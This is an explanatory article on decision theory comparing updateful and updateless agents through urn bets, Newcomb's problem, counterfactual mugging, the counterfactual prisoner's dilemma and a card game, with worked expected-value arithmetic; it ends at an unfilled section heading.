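# Linked decisions across possible worlds: when an agent should count outcomes in worlds its observations have excluded

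## Conditioning on observations, and when it can go wrong

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. In the standard form, the agent assigns a probability to each way things might be and a utility to each outcome, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. It then picks the option with the highest expected utility, the average utility weighted by probability. When the agent learns something, it revises the probabilities before choosing, so possibilities the evidence has ruled out no longer affect the calculation.

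Hardly anyone objects to that last step in ordinary life, but some decision theorists think it is a mistake when the agent's choice is tied to what happens, or would have happened, in the situations it has ruled out. They think the agent should keep giving those situations their original weight. The first example is a bet on which they agree with everyone else.

### A bet on an urn

An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. A dealer draws a ball, shows it to the agent, keeps it out of the urn and offers a bet on the next draw. If the agent accepts, it wins $1 if the second ball is white and loses $1 if the ball is red. Let utility equal dollars.

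After a red ball, nine balls remain and five of them are white, so the bet is worth 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9 of a dollar, about 11 cents. After a white ball, the bet is worth −1/9 of a dollar. The agent should therefore accept after red and decline after white. Once it has seen red, it has no reason to consider how the bet would have gone after white.

A *possible world* is one complete way things could be, given what the agent knew at the start. Four matter here: red then red, red then white, white then red, and white then white. The agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives these worlds before it observes anything, which are 4/18, 5/18, 5/18 and 4/18. When the first ball turns out red, the agent sets the probabilities of the two worlds that begin with white to zero and rescales the other two to add up to one, giving 4/9 and 5/9. This is called *conditioning*, and the two worlds set to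 zero are *excluded worlds*. Observations can also exclude worlds less directly. In the urn example of Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, the agent starts by giving probability one third to each of three hypotheses about how the urn was filled, and the sixth red ball excludes every world in which the urn began with five of each colour.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two observations and two actions, there are four policies. Under the prior, always accepting and never accepting both have an expected value of zero. The best policy is to accept only after red, which gains 1/18 of a dollar on average. Accepting only after white would lose the same amount.

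An *updateful* agent conditions on what it has seen and picks the best action. An *updateless* agent picks the policy that is best according to the prior, then does what that policy prescribes for the observation it has made. Both agents place the same bets with this urn.

### Why conditioning normally works

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, say that conditioning on observation is usually the best policy, and Arbital's short reference entry *Updateless decision theories* says the two methods coincide in "normal problems". Neither source proves this. A short proof exists, but its premises fail in the disputed cases.

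Write w for a world, P(w) for its prior probability, o(w) for the observation the agent makes in w, and π for a policy, so that π(o(w)) is the action the policy assigns there. Suppose that the payoff in w depends only on w and on the action the agent takes in w. Suppose also that the policy has no influence on P(w) or on o(w). The prior expected utility of the policy is then

EU(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π(o(w))), summed over all worlds w.

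Each world goes with one observation. So the worlds sort into groups, one group for each observation o, and the sum becomes a sum of sums:

EU(π) = Σ [ Σ P(w) · U(w, π(o)) ], where the outer sum runs over the observations o and the inner sum over the worlds w in which the agent observes o.

Each group's term depends on the policy only through a single action, π(o). Changing what the agent would do after red changes the red term but not the white one, so the agent can maximise the total by maximising each term separately.

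Dividing one term by P(o), the combined prior probability of the worlds in that group, turns every P(w) into the conditional probability P(w | o), and the term into the expected utility of the action after conditioning. Since P(o) is positive and the agent cannot alter it, dividing by it never changes which action is best. The best policy therefore assigns to each observation an action that a conditioning agent could have picked. (Ties can leave several best policies, and for an observation of probability zero the policy may prescribe anything.) In the urn, the red term is 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18, the figure from the list of policies.

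On this account, the updateless agent keeps the excluded worlds in its sum, but in ordinary cases they make no difference because they contribute the same amount whichever action it considers. Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) makes the same point about computer programs. A program can ignore worlds where it never receives its current input and that are logically independent of its output, without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest.

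Dai's example is another urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the program outputs a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. If it chooses its outputs to maximise its average score over all possible orders of drawing the balls, each output will be the number of red balls left divided by the total number left, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. A conditioning agent would give the same probabilities, but the program reaches them without conditioning.

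### Two ways for the proof to fail

The sum splits into independent terms only because the payoff in each world doesn't depend on what the agent would do in other worlds. Suppose the dealer at the urn is also a *predictor*, a being or machine that forecasts the agent's choices and acts on the forecast (many sources call it Omega), and that its forecasts are always right. When the first ball is white, the dealer gives the agent $1, but only if the agent would have declined the bet after a red ball.

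The payoff in the white worlds now depends on π(red). Under the prior, accepting only after red is still worth 1/18 of a dollar, about 6 cents, while never accepting is worth 1/2 × $1, or 50 cents. An agent that conditions on seeing red ignores the white worlds, so accepting looks 11 cents better than declining, and it accepts. An updateless agent declines, giving up 11 cents for a dollar it would have received in a world it knows is not the actual one. The best-known case in this literature, counterfactual mugging, has the same structure with larger sums.

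Arbital contrasts updateful and updateless agents by which problems count as fair for each. A problem is fair for an updateful agent if the payoff depends only on its behaviour given the inputs it actually received. For an updateless agent, the payoff may also depend on how it would behave given inputs it did not receive.

The other premise was that the policy does not affect the probability of each observation. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which it does. A wealthy trading program faces a researcher who can read its code and predict what it will do. The researcher can release a virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million within a day, and will release it only when quite sure that the program would pay. Once the virus is out, a program that conditions on its observations compares losing $100 million with losing at least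 $150 million, and pays. The researcher can see this in the code and therefore releases the virus. The researcher would not release it against a program whose policy is to refuse, so that program never receives the demand.

In symbols, the weight on each observation is no longer a constant:

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · E[U | o, π(o)], summed over observations.

Maximising the second factor separately for each observation can now lower the total by changing the first factor. This can happen even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose the researcher misjudges the program with probability e, whatever its policy, and refusing costs exactly 150 if the virus is out. A policy of paying then costs 100 × (1 − e) on average and a policy of refusing costs 150 × e, so refusing is better as long as e is below 40 per cent.

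The arithmetic can't settle whether the conditioning agent is irrational, because it scores policies by the prior, and the dispute is over whether the prior is still the right standard after the virus has arrived. Soares and Fallenstein think it is. They argue that an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that conditions, but not the reverse, and that agents do better if they act as they would have bound themselves to act. Others disagree, including the causal decision theorists Simon Burgess and James Joyce. According to Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, Burgess and Joyce accept that a rational agent may want to bind its later self and yet, if unbound, do the opposite when the time comes. On that view, the agent facing the virus pays, though it regrets having been predictable.

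### Linked decisions

Both failures depend on a tie between what the agent does and something that happens elsewhere. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) makes this tie precise by defining *linking* as any restriction on which combinations of decisions two agents could reach.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much such a restriction can matter. Two players each cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with some fixed probability p expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, and so defects. But if the two are identical deterministic agents, the two outcomes in which their decisions differ cannot occur, so each player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

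The definition doesn't require one decision to cause the other, and the idea extends easily to an act in one world and a forecast in another. In the dealer's urn example, what the agent does after red must match what the dealer in a white world expects it to do after red. Armstrong also considers linkings that become true because the agents believe in them, which matter when several people have to choose together.

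Whether and how tightly two decisions are linked depends on what is making the other decision. A copy of the agent runs the same procedure on the same input. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators adding 6288 and 1048. Both will show 7336, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and were built by civilisations that never met. Their designs can also differ, as long as they compute the same thing.

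A prediction comes from a model of the agent, which might be a full simulation or a few notes on scratch paper. Because the model can be wrong, the restriction on joint decisions becomes probabilistic. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, represent this with a *dependence function*, which takes the agent's policy as input and returns the policy of whatever depends on it. For a copy of the agent, the function returns the same policy. For a predictor who is right 75 per cent of the time, it returns a 75 per cent chance of the matching forecast.

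An imperfect link between two agents' choices can still determine which choice is better. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the opponent matches the agent's choice with probability q and does the opposite otherwise. Cooperation is then worth 2q and defection q + 3(1 − q), so cooperation is better whenever q exceeds 3/4. At the 90 per cent that Soares and Fallenstein mention, cooperation is worth 1.8 and defection 1.2.

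Yudkowsky and Soares reserve the term *subjunctive dependence* for systems whose behaviour depends on the same function, so similarity alone is not enough. A calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo may both happen to be pink, but the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the buyer in Paris had chosen green.

Many cases fall between the calculators' sums and their colours, and how to treat them is disputed. Cooper and colleagues imagine twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who reason alike without being copies. In one version, if Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³, which rises from 1/6 when Dorothea is sure to defect to 5/6 when she is sure to cooperate. This is the probability she would get if Theodora ran three simulations of her, followed the majority five times out of six, and otherwise did the opposite. Cooper and colleagues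 count this as a link and not only a correlation, because for them dependence is a matter of what the agent's policy leads her to believe about the other party. For Yudkowsky and Soares, the answer would depend on whether the sisters compute the same function. Thought experiments can stipulate such dependencies, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a method for working them out from observation and experiment.

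### Four theories

The theories in dispute differ on how an agent should work out what would follow from a choice, and on whether it should condition on what it has seen. Their names tend to conflate these two questions. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate them by giving each approach to the first question an updateful and an updateless formula. In these formulas, U is utility and E[ ] is an expected value. The notation do(x), from Judea Pearl's work on causation, means setting x from outside, so that whatever x affects changes and everything else stays the same.

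Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the usual test. An agent may take an opaque box alone or take both it and a clear box that holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor that has been right 99 per cent of the time forecast that the agent would take only that box. Otherwise it is empty.

Under **causal decision theory (CDT)**, the agent chooses the action with the best expected effects. The updateful formula is E[U | do(action), observation], and the updateless one is E[U | do(policy)]. If the opaque box is full with probability p, then under the updateful formula taking both boxes beats taking one by $1,000 whatever p is, because the act cannot change the contents. An agent using the updateless formula takes one box, because its policy affects the forecast, though its act does not. It still defects against a twin, because its policy does not affect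 the twin's.

An agent following **evidential decision theory (EDT)** chooses the action that would be the best news about the outcome. It treats its own choice as evidence, so it maximizes E[U | action, observation] when updateful and E[U | policy] when updateless, without the do( ). In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has one of $11,000. Critics point to a case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent seems bound to abstain, because abstaining is good news about the lesion, even though it cannot affect the lesion. Some defenders reply with versions of EDT that smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that those versions also take both boxes.

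**Functional decision theory (FDT).** The agent chooses as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares set the theory out at length, and Levinstein and Soares defended it in a philosophy journal in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020). MacDermott and colleagues write it as E[U | do(policy)], the same formula as for updateless CDT, but the graph behind do( ) now includes logical as well as physical dependence. An FDT agent takes one box, cooperates with its twin and smokes. The updateful counterpart, E[U | do(action), observation], needs a different graph, in which the arrow runs from the action to the policy, so that choosing an action also determines the agent's policy. As far as MacDermott and colleagues knew, this variant was new. The drawback of FDT is that the agent must ask what would follow if a fixed mathematical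 function had a different output from the one it has, and no satisfactory account of such questions exists.

**Updateless decision theory (UDT).** Dai posed the problem for a program that knows its own source code, S, and must choose an output after receiving an input X containing all its memories and sense data. The program considers all the worlds it cares about, each represented as another program that may call S. For every possible output Y, it estimates how those worlds would unfold if S returned Y on input X, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. It uses X to identify which calls to S its choice controls, not as evidence against any of the worlds. The updateless formula is again E[U | do(policy)], with logical dependence included. Replacing it with E[U | do(action), observation] would make the theory no longer updateless.

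As first stated, UDT chooses an output only for the input received, without choosing the rest of the policy. This can fail when two copies receive different inputs and win only if they give different answers, because each copy optimises its own output and has no way to determine which of them should give which answer. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the revised version, UDT1.1. The program first computes the expected utility of every complete mapping from inputs to outputs, without looking at its input, and chooses the best one. It then looks up the output which that mapping assigns to its input.

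Choosing a whole policy is not enough if the agent first conditions on its observations. If it treats the virus's release as certain, refusing costs $150 million and paying costs $100 million, whether it compares policies or single acts. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent that wants to act as it would have bound itself to act must both evaluate policies and leave its observations out of the evaluation.

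## Paying because the coin could have landed otherwise: counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives the best-known case with the structure of the dealer's bet. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin, that the coin landed tails, and that it would like $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would pay the $100 after tails. Omega can predict this even if the coin lands heads and it never asks.

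The agent had not heard of the game before the toss, so it had no chance to promise anything. It will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot earn it a reputation or a place in later rounds. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a truly random toss would land heads in some branches of reality, and the agent might think of its $100 as buying $10,000 for an equally real version of itself. Because this coin is deterministic, it lands tails in nearly every branch, and the agent cannot think of its payment that way.

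Under the prior, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. Both calculations are correct. They rank paying and refusing differently because the payoff in the heads world depends on what the agent would do after tails, so the proof that conditioning is harmless does not apply.

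Judged by the prior, paying can be better even if Omega is a poor predictor. If Omega's forecast is right with probability q whatever the agent's policy, paying is worth 5,000q − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − q), so paying is better when q exceeds 50.5 per cent. Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* uses the mugging as its first worked example, written as a short program with the two sides of the coin swapped. To choose its output, the agent has to examine Omega's prediction function and estimate how much outputting "give $100" would raise the probability that Omega predicts payment. With these sums, paying is better if that increase exceeds one percentage point.

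Agents that follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay when Omega asks, though they would see the value of agreeing beforehand, as LessWrong's entry *updateless decision theory* points out. An EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because doing so is evidence that the box it is about to open contains the large prize. Paying Omega, however, would give it evidence only about what would have happened after heads, and it already knows that the coin landed tails.

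A conditioning agent can have reason to pay, without any change to its theory, if it might be a simulation. Soares and Fallenstein remark that an agent which refuses blackmail acts as if it couldn't tell whether it was seeing the real virus or was part of the blackmailer's prediction. Suppose the agent in the mugging really can't tell, because after heads Omega predicts its choice by running a simulation so detailed that the simulated agent has the experience of facing Omega after tails. An agent that hears "tails" may then be in the simulation. If it gives that a probability of one half and cares about the real agent's money, paying has an expected value of $4,950 even after conditioning. But the argument fails if Omega predicts without simulating the agent, for example by using a proof or a few notes. The rest of the debate assumes that the agent knows it is the real one.

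### What the agent would have promised

Given some warning, the agent could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega's request. Even a CDT agent would have paid up to $4,950 for the chance to sign. The first argument for paying is that an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, even if it never signed a contract.

A comment under Nesov's post supports paying by imagining that the coin had landed the other way. Omega apologises and explains that it would have given the agent $10,000 had it not predicted that the agent would refuse to pay $100. Anyone hearing this would wish they were the sort of person who pays. The commenter argues that, since the two results are equally likely, one should want to be that sort of person now, which means paying when Omega asks.

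The reply is that the agent never signed a contract. With a contract in force, refusing would cost $1,000 and paying would cost $100, so even a conditioning agent would pay. Without one, refusing costs nothing. Before the toss, the agent had a good reason to become a payer, but it isn't obvious that the reason still holds once the agent learns that the coin landed tails. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that acts as though it had promised to take one box finds the million in it. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that acts after tails as though it had promised to pay loses $100, while an agent that refuses loses nothing.

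Another commenter offers a more familiar version of the obligation. A lottery firm is selling its last two tickets at $100 each, and one of them is worth $10,000. The householder is out, so a neighbour, Bob, buys a ticket on their behalf, picks the loser, and later asks for his $100 back. Some readers thought they would owe Bob the money. Others objected that a neighbour's goodwill is worth having and that Bob may do such favours again. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings from someone who would not have repaid him. If he would have handed them over anyway, the two outcomes aren't linked. Given these differences, Bob's story gives little independent support for paying Omega.

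The Effective Altruism Forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes that paying reflects a consideration separate from decision theory, something like cooperating with one's past self, and that the recommendation seems less absurd when described that way. This may well be why some people find paying natural. But the agent's past self knew nothing of Omega and asked for nothing, so the agent would be honoring a request its past self would have made if it had known. Someone who doubts that hypothetical promises are binding will probably have the same doubt about such a request.

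In one commenter's higher-stakes version, Omega says that it would have explained how to build a friendly artificial general intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but that it wants the agent to murder fifteen people because the coin landed tails. Calculating from the prior might still favour complying. A reply in the same thread is that anyone who seems to be facing such an offer has more likely gone insane. That is sensible, but it rejects the premise that Omega is real and honest. If everybody knows that Omega exists and keeps its word, the reply no longer applies, and the agent still has to decide whether it must do something terrible because of a bargain it never made.

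### Who ends up better off

The argument from imitation, which Soares and Fallenstein made about the virus, doesn't involve promises. An agent that chooses a policy can imitate one that conditions on its observations, but not the reverse, so the policy chooser does better whenever the two methods differ.

No one disputes that the policy chooser's best option is at least as good as the conditioning agent's policy, since that policy is always among the options. In the mugging, the policy chooser can pick "pay", worth $4,950, or "refuse", worth nothing, whereas conditioning always leads to "refuse". Both values are calculated under the prior, though, and among agents that Omega has actually asked for money, those who refuse are $100 ahead. The wider choice is therefore an advantage only if the prior is still the right standard for comparing policies after Omega has asked. The $4,950 average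 can't be used to prove that the heads world deserves a weight of one half, because it already assumes that weight.

If a thousand agents each faced a separate toss, they would make about $4.95 million between them if they all paid when asked, and nothing if they all refused. The same holds for a single agent playing a thousand times. But Nesov excludes both situations by stipulating one toss, one request and no later round.

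Even a real difference in wealth wouldn't persuade everyone. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which almost everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars and most people who take both get $1,000. He still holds that taking both is rational, because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. He doesn't think that one kind of agent faring better shows that its choice is the rational one.

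Defenders of paying answer the charge of circularity by saying that people work out decision theories in advance, to guide choices they have yet to face, when the coin could still land either way. Refusing is also awkward, because the refuser agrees before the toss that the best plan is "if tails, pay", then drops the plan on learning that the coin landed tails, the condition the plan provided for. Ordinarily, an agent uses new information to choose which part of its plan to carry out, and doesn't come to regret that part.

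That seems a real drawback of refusing, but a refuser can accept it and reply that the plan was best for an agent that had to consider both results, whereas it now has only one to consider. Its standard of counting only the tails world is as disputed as the standard of judging by the prior. Each side can therefore approve its own choice by its own standard, so neither the $4,950 nor the $100 settles the dispute.

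### What a designer would build

An agent that can rewrite its own code or build a successor has to decide which decision theory the result should use. Before the toss, even a CDT agent would choose to build an agent that pays. The LessWrong entry treats this as an AI safety issue, because a system that disagrees with its own later choices has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* turns the idea into a rule that an agent should do what its creator would want. The agent imagines that its creator had unlimited time to write a table with the best response to every possible input, then looks up the input it has received. The response listed for Omega's request would be to give the $100, since that had the highest expected value when the creator wrote the code. Another commenter calls this "pass the buck" decision theory.

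*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent would choose not to modify itself. It says that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Its simplest theorem concerns UDT1.1, the version of updateless decision theory that picks a whole policy. The theorem assumes that the problem is fair, meaning that the agent's utility depends only on what it ends up doing. For example, its utility can depend on whether it walks east, but not on whether it is written in C++.

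The proof compares any policy under which the agent modifies itself with one that produces the same outward behaviour without the modification. For example, a robot that would have rewired itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to, and later act as the rewired robot would have acted. The two policies are worth the same by the fairness assumption, so an agent using UDT1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. A CDT agent that expects a mugging, by contrast, would pay to change its decision theory.

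Stability counts in favour of UDT1.1, but it doesn't prove that a refuser is making a mistake after tails. A designer's preference for payers depends on what the designer knows. A designer who knew that the coin had landed tails, and that its successor was about to meet Omega, would build a refuser. To prefer the judgement of a designer who doesn't know the result, one must already think that the choice should be made without knowing how the coin landed.

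The timing of Omega's examination also matters. Suppose Omega reads the agent's code on Monday, and the agent can rewrite itself on Tuesday. On Wednesday Omega tosses the coin, using Monday's reading for its forecast. On Tuesday, a CDT agent regards the forecast as fixed. Becoming a payer would cost it $50 on average and gain it nothing, so it stays a refuser.

Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to show that CDT agents turn themselves into good policy choosers only for problems that begin after the change. A researcher studies a copy of a trading program's original code to decide whether to release a virus, and the program can rewrite itself before the researcher decides. A CDT agent sees no connection between its own choice to rewrite itself and the copy's choice. If it is certain that the copy would reject the change, it expects the virus whatever it does, and would rather pay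 $100 million than lose $150 million. It would therefore pay as much as $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses. The argument from design supports paying in general only if the designer already reasons about logical links as well as causes.

### A predictor that rewards refusers

A commenter under Nesov's post invented a second predictor, No-mega, as a counterweight to Omega. No-mega describes the mugging to the agent and, without offering it a choice, predicts whether it would have paid if Omega had asked it for $100 and it had never met No-mega. No-mega gives the agent $10,000 if it would have refused and nothing if it would have paid.

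Now refusers get rich and payers don't, so the bare fact that some predictor rewards payers can't be a reason to pay. The commenter then combines the two cases. A box contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise contains Omega, who tosses the coin and plays the usual game. A policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p. Paying is better as long as p is below 99/299, or about 33 per cent. (A reader who worked this out in the thread got 9/29, having counted the $100 as $1,000.)

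Yudkowsky replied that he would collect No-mega's money only if it asked what he would do *knowing* about No-mega. As first described, it asks what someone who has never met it would do, so he would presumably get nothing. Others in the thread pointed out that one could also invent a third predictor that rewards payers, and that without evidence for either this predictor or No-mega, there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. If the two are equally likely and offer equal prizes, they cancel out and Omega's game is unchanged.

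The anti-mugging therefore doesn't refute the updateless verdict on the original case, which includes no rival predictor. But it does show how much that verdict depends on the prior. A conditioning agent that meets Omega can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent can't, because a No-mega in an excluded world might be paying out according to what the agent does now. The figure of $4,950 depends on taking Omega's existence and the rules of the game as given, with only the toss uncertain. A strictly updateless agent would instead start with a probability for every predictor that might reward or punish its policy, including those it will never meet.

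Demski and colleagues describe a counterfactual mugging in which the agent stands to lose $10 or gain $100 on the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The agent watches several demonstration tosses before the one that counts. Whether an updateless agent should learn from these tosses depends on what Omega does.

If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should also use them to estimate the bias. It should pay if the probability of the losing side is below 10/11, the point at which $10 times the chance of losing equals $100 times the chance of winning. But Omega may instead award the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, taken across all the demonstrations it might have seen. Paying after a given demonstration then adds $50 times that demonstration's probability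 to the expected prize, and costs at most $10 times that probability. The agent should therefore pay whatever the tosses suggest, since Omega doesn't base the award on those particular tosses either.

### A coin that costs $100 on either side

The arguments so far all count money that the agent would receive in a world it knows is not actual. The *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, a two-sided version of the mugging, avoids this. Omega tosses a fair coin, tells the agent the result, and asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. Omega then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

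| Policy | If heads | If tails | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both results | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both results | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that treats its response to tails as separate reasons that paying costs $100 whatever it would have done on tails, so it refuses. It would refuse after tails for the same reason, so it ends up with nothing whichever way the coin falls, while an agent that pays on both results ends up with $9,900. The payer is richer in the actual world, so we can rank the two agents without averaging across worlds, and the objection that the prior counts money from an excluded world doesn't apply.

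Choosing a whole policy after conditioning on the coin flip doesn't help. An agent that sees heads and asks which policy does best in the heads world will choose to pay only after tails, because that policy earns it $10,000 and lets it keep its money. If it sees tails, it will choose to pay only after heads, so it refuses in both worlds.

Someone who would refuse in the original mugging can still pay in this one, for instance by arguing that the two responses are linked. The agent reasons the same way and faces practically the same choice after heads and after tails. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma would not expect to choose differently because one's room had green walls and the other's had blue, and the side of the coin may matter no more than the colour of the walls. If so, an agent that pays after heads can infer that it would have paid after tails, and that Omega will therefore give it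 $10,000. It pays to gain money in the actual world. In the original mugging, paying would bring no such gain, so the agent can consistently refuse.

The objection to this is that the two responses are to different observations, so logic doesn't require them to match. A program could pay after heads and refuse after tails. But paying after heads can still be worthwhile if the responses don't always match. Let a be the probability that the agent would pay after tails given that it pays after heads, and b the same probability given that it refuses after heads. After heads, paying is worth 10,000a − 100 and refusing is worth 10,000b, so the agent should pay if a exceeds b by more than one percentage point.

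A further variant is meant to break the link between the two requests by making them unequal. Omega asks for $100 after heads and $200 after tails, so an agent can no longer say that it faces the same choice twice. Paying on both results still leaves it with $9,900 or $9,800, and refusing on both leaves it with nothing. But the change does rather little to force the agent to think in policies. To justify paying after tails, the link now has to raise the chance of receiving the $10,000 by two percentage points instead of one, and an agent that notices how small both sums are beside $10,000 will probably treat the requests alike.

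A bigger difference tests the idea better, so suppose Omega asks for $9,000 after tails. An agent that pays on both results still comes out ahead in either world, by $9,900 after heads or $1,000 after tails. An agent that judges each act by what it reveals about its response to the other result will pay the $9,000 only if paying raises the probability that it would have paid after heads by more than 90 percentage points. If the link between its responses is weaker than that, it refuses after tails and misses a gain that was available for certain. An agent that compares policies by the prior doesn't need to estimate the link.

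The two-sided case therefore refutes the rule that an agent may ignore what it would have done in excluded worlds, since that can determine how much money it gets in the actual world. Justifying payment in the original mugging requires the stronger conclusion that outcomes in excluded worlds matter in their own right.

### From one output to a whole policy

How an agent's responses to different observations hang together was also the problem that led Dai to revise his theory. UDT1, the version of August 2009, chooses one output at a time. In the notation of Demski and colleagues, where π\*(o) is the action that the agent in fact takes on observation o, and E is an expected value under the prior:

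π\*(o) = the action a that maximises E[U | π\*(o) = a].

The formula conditions on the agent's own action and does not use the do( ) operator. LessWrong's entry on *updateless decision theory* quotes Soares as saying that Dai does not endorse FDT's reliance on causal graphs and wants something closer to evidential conditioning under uncertainty about logic.

UDT1 pays in both muggings. In the two-sided case, it calculates that paying after heads gains 0.5 × $10,000 in the tails world and loses 0.5 × $100 in the heads world, for a net gain of $4,950 whatever it does after tails. The same calculation applies to paying after tails. Each output's contribution to the total doesn't depend on the other output, so choosing them separately gives the best policy even if they aren't linked.

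The method can fail when the value of one output depends on another. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the agent thinks its other choice is red with probability r, regardless of what it does now. Pressing green is then worth 10(1 − r) and pressing red is worth 5r, so it presses red if r is greater than 2/3. If r is that high on both occasions, it presses red twice and gets $5 when it could have had $10. Each press was the best response to the other, so changing only one would not have helped. If the experimenter made the two occasions indistinguishable, UDT1 would press green both times, since a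 single output would cover both.

Dai published the repair in February 2010. UDT1.1 chooses all the outputs at once:

π\* = the policy π that maximises E[U | π\* = π].

The four possible policies for choosing red or green on the two occasions are worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and UDT1.1 picks the one worth $10. It doesn't need to guess what it will do on the other occasion, because each policy specifies a color for both.

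In McAllister's formal statement, UDT1 relies on a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the world programs will unfold in a certain way, E, if the algorithm returns output Y on input X. A UDT1 agent will get the $10 if, under its M, pressing green now is near-proof of pressing green on the other occasion, so one could object that UDT1 was never really broken. But the coordination then comes from M, and UDT1 contains no rule for finding such an M. UDT1.1 instead uses M(f, E), where f fixes the output for every input. It may still be hard to know how the world would respond to f, but M no longer depends on a guess about the agent's own behaviour.

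The repair requires an agent to choose its response to every possible observation in one huge calculation. Demski and colleagues doubt that a powerful agent could ever do this, since realistic agents have to think again when a situation arises. For the same reason, they are dissatisfied with their theorem about UDT1.1, in which a single calculation settles everything and the agent never has to judge whether to trust its later decisions. They would rather prove that UDT1 tiles. To do this, they first assume outright that the agent falls into no trap like the one with the buttons.

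A later proof relies less on that assumption but allows each self-modification to change only one response. It also requires the agent to know how good its best future choice will be before knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing the value of one's next chess move without knowing the move. They present all these results as sketches.

### Hiding a low card

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a card game that they consider equivalent to the mugging, with an ordinary but shrewd opponent instead of Omega. If the two are equivalent, the mugging's force doesn't depend on a nearly magical predictor, though it can seem to.

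Alice and Bob play a game once. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants p to be as low as possible. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High, so he minimises his expected loss by stating the probability he believes. Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, but he is in the next room and can't see her face.

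Alice sees that her card is Low. If she shows it, Bob will say zero and she will lose nothing, the best possible result. If she hides it, and Bob knows that she hides every card, he will say one half and she will lose 25 cents. If Alice conditions on what she has seen, she will show the card.

But Bob can work out that she is the kind of player who shows Low cards. When her card is High, he will take her hiding it as proof, and she will lose a dollar. Showing Low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average (0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $1), while never showing a card costs her 25 cents. Hiding the Low card is like paying Omega because she gives up 25 cents in the actual world, but would have saved 75 cents in the world where her card is High.

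As in the mugging, the result depends on the link between Alice's choice and someone else's model of it. If Bob expected her to show Low cards and she hid one anyway, he would say that it was High, and hiding it would cost her the full dollar. Hiding a Low card makes sense only if Bob's expectations follow her actual policy. People are in a similar position when they refuse to comment on any rumour, even a false one, so that their silence reveals nothing when a rumour is true. But they usually face many rumours and can recover later what they lose by not denying one, whereas Alice plays only once.

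Demski and Garrabrant favour an updateless approach for games like this, because Alice can keep a secret if she does what her earlier self would have committed to. They add that the approach makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation that might come up. Alice can list the two cards in advance, but an agent that has to think of new possibilities as it goes along may face a situation to which its earlier self gave no probability, and then it has no earlier judgement to follow.

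## Seeing the prediction before choosing: transparent boxes and Parfit's hitchhiker

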